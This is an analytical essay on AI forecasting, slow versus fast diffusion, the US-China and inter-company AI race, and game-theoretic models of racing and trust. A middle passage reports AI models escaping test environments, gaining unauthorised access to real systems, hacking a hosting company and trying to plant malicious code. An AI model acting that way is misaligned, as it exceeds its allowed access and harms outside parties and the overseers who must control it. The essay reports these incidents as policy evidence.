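The AI Futures Project deserves credit for moving its dates in both directions. If a group's revisions always went the same way, readers could predict the next one, and the group should have made it already. Campaigners trying only to frighten people would have had little reason to publish later dates in January. But the revisions were large enough to show that the evidence had only loosely constrained the earlier dates. In August, Lifland's 80% range for the Automated Coder ran from June 2027 to October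 2070, according to Lifland and colleagues. Even that wide range gave little indication of how far one outside assessment would move the forecast by November.

The agreement among that November's forecasters is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Patel, Christiano and the AI Futures Project all relied on METR's assessment. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped Patel research and write the essay. The day after Christiano's interview appeared, Häggström (2026) cited it in *Timelines are getting crazy short* as a further reason to expect dramatic change within months. These forecasters may all be right, but if METR overestimated the acceleration, they are all wrong.

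Secrecy makes the problem worse. When outsiders see inside a company only occasionally, their forecasts jump each time they do, and a jump may reflect months of progress that insiders already knew about. Regularly publishing a few internal measurements would probably improve these forecasts more than building another model on the same data.

Erdil, the least alarmed of these forecasters, still gives at least a 10% chance of an intelligence explosion within three years, and the AI Futures Project thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher will more likely than not arrive in 2027. These are different events, but either probability is high enough to justify preparing now. Because the forecasts differ so much, it makes sense to plan for several possible dates. The dates are also too unstable to justify dropping a consultation or a law that would take a year on the grounds that it would certainly finish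 too late.

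## Would slow adoption leave society more time?

Even if we knew exactly when AI would take over AI research, we would not know when hospitals, courts and factories would change. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect those changes to take decades. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, is probably the best-known argument that society has more time than forecasts of AI capability suggest. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed society gradually while people stayed in control.

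### From invention to diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish four stages that people often treat as one. Invention is the development of new AI methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product. Diffusion is the wider process by which its use spreads, often with new laws and ways of organising work. They think the later stages would stay slow even if invention became arbitrarily fast. They also think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so they give the speed of invention much less weight than most forecasters do.

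Electricity is their main example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power hardly affected productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little until they redesigned their buildings around production lines, which also meant training and managing workers differently.

Safety concerns slow adoption further. Narayanan and Kapoor compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most of these systems relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods. More complex models can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for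 sepsis, so it was partly predicting something the doctor already knew.

Testing in the real world also takes time. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better cars collected better data. This took more than two decades because developers could not safely put many unproven cars on the road.

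According to Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, this would mean that each advance in an intelligence explosion had to wait until people had widely deployed the one before. The essay adds that AI with superhuman programming skills might avoid the wait if it had learned enough general skills to advance in other fields without much feedback. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress roughly doubled is some evidence against the strict version of the claim, because hospitals and courts did not have to reorganise first. However, Anthropic may have learned a good deal from the programmers who use its models.

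### Resilience or emergency powers

If harm arises mostly when people use AI, governments can do much of their work at that point. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, the capacity to limit harm and recover from it. Their proposals include protecting whistleblowers, requiring companies to report accidents, hiring more technical experts in government and helping defenders to use AI. They think these measures would be worthwhile however AI develops.

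They are much more doubtful about nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning the publication of model weights. If a country relies on keeping a model secret and the model leaks, it may have no other defence. Keeping AI in a few hands also concentrates power, which they consider a more likely source of harm than a rogue superintelligence. They admit that some policies they prefer, such as allowing open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control, so they would pursue those cautiously and be ready to change course.

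In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor replied to the writer Derek Thompson in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* Thompson accepted that AI would affect jobs slowly but wanted the government to be able to keep dangerous models off the market. Narayanan and Kapoor call a measure extraordinary if it restricts people because of harm that has not yet happened, burdens companies for what others might do with their products, or bypasses normal lawmaking. The more of these features a measure has, the stronger the justification it needs. They think milder measures, such as voluntary testing before release, could give defenders time to prepare. But they estimate that openly available models are only a few months behind the best closed ones, so they expect the extra time from restrictions to last months at most.

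They also say AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium for nuclear weapons. This seems too strong for training a leading model, which still takes a great many specialised chips, but fair for running a finished one.

In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor use the argument from slow diffusion to predict what will happen to jobs. But they explain that misuse is different, because attackers can use a new capability without first reorganising a large institution.

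Defenders often can't adopt AI quickly. A hospital that takes years to adopt AI for diagnosis may take just as long to use it to find weaknesses in its own network. Slow adoption would then give its radiologists more time to adjust but leave its security staff less time to prepare for attacks. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that hospitals, schools and power grids are badly defended, and recall that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites in the early days of the internet. They want governments to pay for better defences, but they also describe the US government as poor at the kind of legislation and coordination this requires. If the window is short, that is a serious weakness in a strategy of resilience, although any treaty would also depend on the same government to negotiate and enforce it.

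### The 2026 version

Narayanan's July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), is the most recent full statement of the view. He now explicitly says the framework is right "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but doubts that any achievement in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. A cancer drug designed by a superintelligence would still need clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years.

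Narayanan uses software as his test case because programmers adopted AI early. Writing and debugging code was about a third of a software engineer's job. The rest was deciding what to build, checking it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. If AI cut the time spent on code to zero and changed nothing else, a nine-month project would still take six months. Narayanan thinks the slowest stage, in which the industry reorganises around AI, has hardly begun even in software.

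Narayanan also predicts in the keynote that recursive self-improvement would mostly improve things that a computer can check, such as speed and efficiency, and would do much less for creativity. Since then, AI has solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. This is consistent with the prediction, because computers can check proofs, but his remark that language models seemed nowhere close to the great feats of human invention is now out of date.

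### The case that AI is abnormal

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project forecasters behind AI 2027 had already disputed six of the original essay's theses. Several of their objections are about speed.

They argue that Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, while the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. Few hospitals had a good AI tool for predicting sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, usually without waiting for their hospital to approve it. Another study found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. People can consult a chatbot much as they would a junior colleague, so they don't need a special system or a training course.

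These figures show fast adoption, but they don't show that hospitals or law firms work very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The AI Futures Project answers that hours can be a poor measure of importance, since an official could get the formula for a national tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. That is true of some decisions, but replacing most of a firm's staff would take many hours of AI work.

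Their more damaging objection is that AI companies, the government and the military matter most in their scenario, so how fast hospitals adopt AI makes little difference. AI companies are lightly regulated, know the technology better than anyone and can use a new model as soon as it works. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly left military AI out of their essay, so they give no reason to expect the military to adopt AI slowly.

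The two sides also disagree about whether learning from the real world has to be slow. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive after a few months of irregular practice, so learning to drive can't inherently require decades of testing. AI might learn from far fewer examples in future. One reader objected that people may learn quickly because evolution has equipped them with skills such as balance, which AI would have to acquire some other way. The comparison shows that learning to drive need not take decades, but it does not show when AI will learn as efficiently as people do. Even efficient learning would not remove every delay, because researchers would still have to wait five years to see whether a drug was safe after that long.

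Narayanan and Kapoor expect automation to increase gradually, without a single moment when AI begins to improve itself. The AI Futures Project agrees there will be no sudden jump, but does not find this reassuring, because progress that doubles every month is just as continuous as progress that doubles every decade and leaves far less time to respond.

Their last objection applies even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right and the most dangerous AI is 25 or even 50 years away. Earlier generations could have cheaply slowed the spread of antibiotic resistance, and people now wish they had. A distant deadline weakens the case for emergency powers, but some preparation would still be worth its cost.

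### What both sides accept

In November 2025 the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people. They also agreed that if strong AGI arrived within ten years, it would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can build it in a laboratory, because they think it would need long experience of the outside world.

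Some of this common ground has since disappeared. Both groups thought strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and the AI 2027 authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later, the AI Futures Project thought AI might well surpass the best experts before 2028. Both groups also expected AI to still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which is hard to reconcile with the hundreds of open mathematical problems AI has already solved.

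Both groups believe that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous, perhaps catastrophic, and this agreement has become more important. Both want companies to tell the public about new capabilities and safety incidents. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore do not think slow adoption makes it safe to ignore what happens inside AI companies.

### The evidence on adoption

The economic evidence of early 2026 mostly fits the normal view. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Thompson found that US economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI. Narayanan makes a similar point about software engineers and radiologists. These figures count against predictions of immediate mass unemployment. They are less useful for deciding between the two groups, because both expected AI to look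 normal at this stage. Early effects could also be missing from the unemployment rate, which can stay low while firms stop hiring.

Narayanan's team has found one reason why employers might be slow to adopt AI agents. If an agent that succeeds 70% of the time always succeeds on the same tasks, a firm can safely give it those tasks, but if it may fail at any task without warning, someone has to check everything. Most tests of agents don't distinguish between these cases. The team measured reliability, which covers consistency and related qualities, in models released over about two years. It rose by only five or ten percentage points, while accuracy rose sharply. This supports the view that adoption will be slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

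Adoption inside AI companies has been much faster. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, and OpenAI's researchers came to rely heavily on coding agents within months. Both examples support the AI Futures Project's claim that the companies best placed to cause an intelligence explosion are also the quickest to adopt AI.

Customers' spending is harder to interpret. Anthropic's revenue has grown very quickly, so people clearly value its products, as the AI Futures Project predicted. But customers could spend heavily and still use AI mainly as an assistant, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

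### Risks that don't wait for adoption

A model can be dangerous before any customer has used it. In November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than the public ones, and the companies had struggled to contain or control them in tests. Some insiders expected to solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training. Employees were also discussing whether to keep future models inside the company, though Anthropic pointed out that this would not make them safe.

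Keeping a model inside a company almost completely stops its diffusion, but the company may still use it a great deal. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a model that Anthropic had no plans to release but used "heavily" for programming, generating data and work by agents.

Internal models have already affected outsiders. That summer, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, Fortune (2026) reported. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents hacked into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UK AI Security Institute also recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by the two companies' models during cybersecurity tests, including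 attempts to create false identities online and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

These incidents were far from a takeover, and both companies had time to pause some of their tests and add safeguards. But the incidents are strong evidence against the idea that AI's risks mostly arise only after deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that a company which uses a model internally has deployed it. In that case, deployment can happen as soon as training ends, so it no longer provides a delay of years. The incidents do less to weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's practical advice, which AI companies could apply to their own models. They recommend giving an AI system only the access it needs, monitoring it, and cutting it off automatically if it crosses a limit.

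The table sorts the main risks by what has to happen before each one can cause serious harm.

| Risk | What has to happen first | Does slow adoption provide more time? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass job loss | Employers reorganise work around AI | Yes, possibly decades |
| Institutions that depend too much on AI | Officials and professionals hand over decisions | Yes, though informal use can spread quickly |
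| Accidents in medicine or transport | Operators trust AI with critical tasks | Yes, especially where regulators require tests |
| Cyberattacks by criminals | Attackers get access to a capable model | No, and slow adoption by defenders makes it worse |
| Loss of control inside a laboratory | A company trains a dangerous model and gives it enough access | No |
| Theft of a model | A thief gets past the company's security | No |
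| Sudden strategic advantage | One company or country gets far enough ahead and uses its lead | Only if it first needs new weapons or factories |

A country could gain a strategic advantage quickly or slowly, depending on what it had to build. If it needed thousands of new robots or missiles, building them would give others time to notice and respond. But a country that could disable a rival's computer networks might need only the AI model and a few data centres.

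### Two windows of different lengths

Two critical windows can therefore be open at once. Suppose an AI company automates its research in 2027, and the rest of the economy takes until 2047 to reorganise around AI. Governments would have 20 years to decide how to share the gains and help people change jobs. But they might have only months to influence what the company did with its automated researchers. Employment statistics would not show that this second window was closing.

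Decisions about retraining, taxes on AI companies, unemployment benefits and rules for AI in hospitals or courts can mostly be made in the longer window. Legislatures can consult widely on these policies, see how they work and amend them. Even a law that takes as long as the EU's AI Act could arrive in time. Emergency powers would be hard to justify for these policies, since a mistake would usually do less harm than shutting people out of decisions about their own work.

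The shorter window covers decisions about how companies protect their models from theft, what access they give their internal models, whom they must tell about dangerous capabilities and what would require them to stop. It also covers military use, where a government could adopt AI without waiting for the rest of the economy. Legislatures can still make these rules, but they have to act before a company or army starts using the systems.

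Better cybersecurity for hospitals and power grids belongs to both the shorter and the longer window. Attacks could come soon and the improvements may take years, so this work needs to start early even if most of the economy changes slowly. The longer window also depends on the shorter one, because a government that lost control of AI in 2028 could no longer choose its employment policy for 2040.

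## Are companies and countries really racing, and how much time does a lead buy?

A race can shorten the critical window even if it doesn't speed up the technology. Suppose a company finishes a powerful system in January and wants nine months to test it before using it to build a successor. It can take all nine if its nearest rival is a year behind, but it may stop after two if it expects the rival to catch up in March. The system is finished in January either way, but competition has removed seven months in which people could have found a fault or decided not to build the successor. Governments lose those months too, because regulators can't act on the results of tests the company didn't run.

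### Why competitors cut safety work

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this pressure, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk of disaster then depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 0.7, the winner's AI has a 70% chance of working properly and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

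Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Every team chooses the safety level that serves it best, given what the others choose.

The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. All n teams then choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. In return, it adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the cost balance when:

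se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves the safety level. With more teams, a shortcut still helps each team as much as before, but the team is less likely to win without it, so it has less to lose by taking the risk. Doubling the hostility also halves the safety level. A higher μ makes everyone safer because skill then matters more than shortcuts.

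Setting μ to 2 in the model's formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and hostility | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak takes chances to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leader cuts its precautions if the runner-up is close. Its safety level is then its lead in capability divided by e, the level of hostility between teams, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3 when e is 1, and 0.6 when e is 0.5. The model therefore supports the idea that a lead allows more safety, but reducing hostility can have just as large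 an effect.

But in some cases, making everything public lowers the risk. With two teams, μ at 1 and e at 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everything is public. Adding teams can also lower the risk when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because only weak teams take chances and the strongest of five is rarely weak.

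The model is better at showing whether each factor raises or lowers risk than at estimating real risks. It assumes that each increase in safety slows a team by the same amount, although some safety work also makes a product more useful. It also leaves out governments, theft and negotiation. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought real teams were close to the case of complete ignorance, since nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now follow one another's releases and test scores, which puts them closer to the more dangerous cases.

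### Is China racing to superintelligence?

American officials often say that a race is under way. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Soon after taking office in 2025, President Trump cancelled his predecessor's basic safety reporting rules for AI companies. Six months later, the White House published an AI plan called "Winning the Race", which proposed removing barriers to innovation (Arbel and Tokson, 2026, *The AI Race Isn't Real*). According to *The Myth of the AI Race* in Foreign Affairs, the plan presents AI as a contest with a single finish line and a single victor.

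China's behaviour fits this description poorly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) conclude in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". They see less secrecy and weaker technology controls than in the nuclear arms race, and no obvious public sign that China is trying to get there first. They also quote *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, in which the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

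Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, wrote in The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. These advisers thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. The country's leaders had not made AGI a national priority, and it was unclear whether they wanted it. They mainly hoped wider use of AI would help the economy move beyond low-cost exports. The government was therefore helping firms of all sizes get data and computing power, and there was no sign of a large investment in a secret AGI project.

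China may be winning the race to deploy AI, which is separate from the race to superintelligence. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) reports that Beijing treats AI as infrastructure and has rapidly introduced it in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals.

Some evidence does suggest that China is racing. China's government announced in 2017 that it aimed to become a world leader in AI by 2030, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* says the gap between the two countries' best models has shrunk quickly, from 12–14 months to 2–3 months, even though the United States had tightened its controls on chip exports. In April 2026, four of the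 six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models, were Chinese.

A small gap shows that Chinese companies could compete in a race to superintelligence, but not that their government wants one. A company that only wanted to sell cheap, useful models would also try to keep up with the best. The gap may be larger than it looks, because Anthropic and OpenAI have models far stronger than those they have released. But Chinese companies may also have unreleased models, so comparing released models can't establish how far apart the two countries are.

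Much of the detailed evidence about Chinese intentions dates from September 2025, before AI solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. Advisers who thought AGI was distant may since have changed their minds. Even Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win the race, wrote in 2024 that China's leaders probably did not yet take AGI seriously. He expected them to "wake up" as the technology improved, so evidence that China is not racing today does little to refute him, though it suggests there may be time to avoid a race. Rendall and colleagues agree that China could start racing, but think American talk of a race might provoke it to do so.

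The US government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing, either. It has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be a strange decision if it believed that whichever country reached superintelligence first would dominate the other.

### Competition between companies

The evidence for a race between American companies is much stronger. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke say these companies are the ones racing to AGI, and that the leading developers are together investing hundreds of billions of dollars in it. None of them can count on staying ahead for long. Asia Society cites usage data from Cursor, a programming tool, in which the top model changed nearly every month in 2025. A company that delayed a release by three months to run extra tests could lose customers to an American competitor even if every Chinese laboratory closed.

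Security shows how this competition can leave everyone worse off. In *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of his 2024 series, Aschenbrenner imagines measures against theft that slow research by 10%. A company that adopted them alone would fall behind its American rivals. If all the companies adopted the measures, none would lose ground to another, and China would find it harder to steal their work. The real slowdown could be larger. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* argues that protection against a determined state would slow both safety and capabilities research "a lot".

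A government can deal with this problem by requiring the same precautions of every company within its borders. It has no such authority over foreign companies, so domestic competition should be easier to solve. The usual objection, which the companies themselves often raise, is that slowing every American company would let China overtake them. The strength of that objection depends on how close China is and what it would do with the extra time. If Chinese developers are three months behind and determined to reach superintelligence, a six-month American delay could put them ahead. If they mostly follow American advances, the delay might slow them too.

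Armstrong and colleagues also suggest encouraging teams to merge, which usually reduces the danger in their model because it leaves fewer competitors. A single national project would end domestic competition, but it would also give a very small group control of the technology, and it might look more threatening to other countries than several companies competing for customers.

### What would a six-month lead buy?

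Aschenbrenner wants the United States to use part of its lead for safety during an intelligence explosion, either by pausing or by moving a large share of its computing power to alignment research. In *Situational Awareness*, he argues that having a two-year lead rather than a two-month lead could decide the outcome, and that two months would leave no margin for safety.

How much time a lead gives a company depends on how soon a rival builds or steals a comparable system. Suppose an American company has just finished an AI that can automate research, and a Chinese rival would need six more months to build one. The American company stops improving its AI to work only on safety, but wants to resume improving it while still two months ahead. The delays in this table are invented to illustrate the calculation.

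| What the rival steals | Months until it catches up | Months of safety work, after a two-month reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 4 |
| The algorithms at the start, which halve its remaining work | 3 | 1 |
| The finished model after a month, which takes another month to get running | 2 | 0 |
| The finished model at the start, which takes a month to get running | 1 | 0 |

Without the reserve, the company could spend all the time shown in the second column on safety. But its rival would then have caught up, creating the tight race that the lead was supposed to prevent. By Aschenbrenner's own standard, even a two-month reserve is too small.

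Theft is the largest threat to the plan, as Aschenbrenner recognises. He estimates that stolen algorithms alone could be worth a tenfold increase in computing power, or more. If Lifland and colleagues are right about how easily China could steal a Superhuman AI Researcher's training method, the first row of the table is the least realistic.

Better security would be worth a considerable delay. A 10% slowdown over a year would set the leader back about 1.2 months, reducing a six-month lead to a little under five. The leader would still be better off if this prevented a theft that would cut the lead to one month. However, Aschenbrenner doubts that companies can provide this protection by themselves. It would require data centres cut off from outside networks, strict vetting of staff and help from intelligence agencies, and some of the work would take years. A company that began only after building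 the dangerous model would have to wait for the protection or go ahead without it.

The lead may not be six months to begin with. Asia Society's estimate of two to three months would leave at most one month for safety work after the reserve, even if nobody stole anything. The AI Futures Project's estimate of seven months would leave five. A company can't be sure which figure is right, and it may waste its lead as a result. If it believes its rival is between two and twelve months behind, it may hurry in case the lead is only two months, even though it really has a year.

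A month could be worth more if AI did much of the safety research. At four times the usual speed, three months would bring a year's worth of work. But people would still have to check the AI's results, and they could not speed up every test. The delay helps only if the leader spends it on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, because it has announced that it wants global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment. A company might also be tempted to use a lead for other things, such as winning customers while it had the best product.

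### The Manhattan trap

A rival might attack instead of trying to catch up. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) accept the main assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. They argue that on these assumptions a race is self-defeating.

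A decisive advantage over a nuclear power would have to include the ability to prevent nuclear retaliation. China or Russia would have good reason to stop an American project before it succeeded, since waiting could mean permanent defeat. They might hack its data centres, bomb chip factories or even use a small nuclear weapon, hoping the United States would not risk a full nuclear war in response. Katzke and Futerman mention a war game about AI development in which countries that had fallen behind regularly turned to military conflict.

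This creates a dilemma for anyone trying to protect a lead. If rivals can steal the American work, they can keep up. If security is so good that they can't, attacking the project becomes more attractive. A country could escape the dilemma in three situations, but Katzke and Futerman find a problem with each:

- Its rivals don't understand how important superintelligence is. In that case they aren't racing, and the country has no need to race against them.
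- It keeps the project secret. This would be very hard, because rivals could notice the huge data centres, the electricity they use and the movements of researchers.
- Its rivals think they can win. They may then prefer racing to attacking, but only because the race is close, so the leader has little time to spend on safety.

Their reply to the first possibility is too quick. Aschenbrenner expects China's leaders to understand eventually what is at stake, and he wants to build a lead before they do. A country can sensibly prepare for a rival that has not yet entered the race, but it also has to consider what happens when the rival notices. A huge American project would probably make China notice sooner.

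The likelihood of an attack remains very uncertain. Rendall and colleagues point out that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that cyberattacks might not stop a project for long, and that China and the United States both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either country starting a war over computer research that looked harmless. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be more likely if one side could see that the other's AI was in the middle of an intelligence explosion. That is also when Aschenbrenner wants the United States to slow down for safety work, so the pause could come when the country is in the most danger.

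Winning without a war might not bring safety or freedom either. Katzke and Futerman argue that only very fast improvement in AI could give one country a decisive advantage, since slower progress would let others keep up or intervene. That speed would also leave the least time to develop ways of controlling the AI. If the controls worked, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over China, so a country that raced to protect democracy could lose it at home.

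### How much trust does restraint need?

People who favour racing often assume that each country does better by going ahead whatever the other does, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back if it expects the other to do the same.

In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Let p be the probability that the other country holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so the countries would need only a little trust in each other.

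The result depends heavily on the payoffs. If holding back together were worth 3 instead of 10, each country would hold back only if it thought the other more likely than not to do the same. If winning alone were worth 12 instead of 2, racing would always be better, and the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner and his critics therefore disagree partly about what a victory would be worth. He hopes that a winner could make itself safe and then set rules for everyone else. Katzke and Futerman expect war, loss of control or the end of democracy to spoil most victories. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

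Both sides could also be wrong about the military advantage. A Lowy Institute writer who studies China's technology doubts that being first would give either country such dominance. If it would not, coming second would hurt national pride and perhaps the economy, but it would not threaten a country's survival. The case for racing would be much weaker, and so would a rival's reason to attack.

Even a country that fears superintelligence may race if it expects its rival to build one anyway. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A government concerned only with survival would race, but it would have reason to hold back if it could get the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

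## Can talk of a race bring the race about?

A government's decision whether to hold back depends partly on what it expects its rival to do, and it bases that expectation partly on what people say. Critics therefore argue that talking about a race can start one.

The sociologist Robert Merton named this pattern in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). Such a prophecy begins as "a false definition of the situation", which becomes true because people act on it. In Merton's example, a rumour spreads in 1932 that a sound bank is about to fail. Depositors rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails. A prediction about people can change what they do, whereas predicting a comet's return doesn't change its orbit.

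Merton also applied the idea to war. Two nations become convinced that war between them is inevitable, so each answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones. Their stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it.

### From words to a race

For AI, the process would have four steps:

1. Officials or company leaders in one country say that a rival is about to gain a decisive lead and there is no time to lose.
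2. The rival's leaders hear this and expect that country to speed up. They may also conclude that it wants to dominate them.
3. They spend more, become more secretive and cut safety work to avoid falling behind.
4. The first country notices the extra effort, takes it as proof that the warning was right, and speeds up too.

Palladium's *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* addresses the second step, arguing that China might act pre-emptively if it took the threat of Western domination through AI seriously. By the fourth step, an observer can't tell from China's spending alone whether the original warning was correct or helped cause the spending. Merton noted that the prophet will cite the outcome as proof of having been right from the start.

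Race talk can also do harm without any foreign reaction. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, assess the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race. These include cutting corners on safety and governance, and a higher chance of conflict. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), which draws on their work, argues that people who think in terms of victory and defeat can come to see ethical concerns as obstacles and stop treating research as a shared project. Laboratories may then take fewer precautions and talk to each other less, even if nobody abroad is competing with them.

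Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the rhetoric had some basis. Companies were already competing for a small pool of talented researchers, and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. Talk that only reports a change of strategy did not cause it, though it may lead others to respond more strongly.

### How a small loss of trust could start a race

A simple game shows when talk of a race could help cause one. Two countries each choose to race or hold back. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome is for the country making the choice.

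| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Holding back is better when 4p > 2 + p, that is, when p is above two thirds.

Suppose a government thinks there is a 70% chance that its rival will hold back. Holding back is worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so it holds back. Then an alarming story lowers its estimate to 60%. Holding back is now worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so it races, although nothing about the rival has changed. The rival sees this and races too, and each country ends up with 2 instead of the 4 it would have had if both had held back.

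Stopping the race would be harder than starting it. A fall in trust of ten percentage points started it, but once each country has watched the other race, its trust in the other may be close to zero. Trust would then have to rise by more than sixty points, to above two thirds, before either country would hold back.

The story has this effect only because trust was already near the threshold. If the government had been 95% sure of its rival, a ten-point fall would have made no difference. In Katzke and Futerman's version of the game, where the threshold is about 11%, the story would have to destroy nearly all trust to have the same effect.

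If the payoff for racing alone is 5 instead of 3, racing is worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, which is more than 4p for every possible p. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, and telling the country that its rival is racing makes no difference because it would race anyway.

Talk about the prize could still matter. A government that comes to believe the winner will take everything may value racing alone at 5 instead of 3. Palladium finds this belief in the early writings of Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who run Anthropic and OpenAI. If such claims persuaded a government, racing would become its best choice even if its opinion of its rival stayed the same.

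### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma?

In a trust dilemma, careless speeches can start a race and better information can prevent one. In a prisoner's dilemma, politer language would do very little to prevent a race, so countries would have to change the payoffs, for instance by agreeing on penalties for whoever races.

Which game countries are playing depends largely on how likely they think they are to lose control of their AI. Suppose that winning safely is worth 5 and a disaster is worth 0. If a country that races alone has a 40% chance of disaster, racing alone is worth 3 on average, and the game is a trust dilemma. If the chance of disaster is 10%, racing alone is worth 4.5, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. With the other payoffs unchanged, the game changes at 20%. Two governments with the same ambitions could therefore be playing different games because they disagree about alignment.

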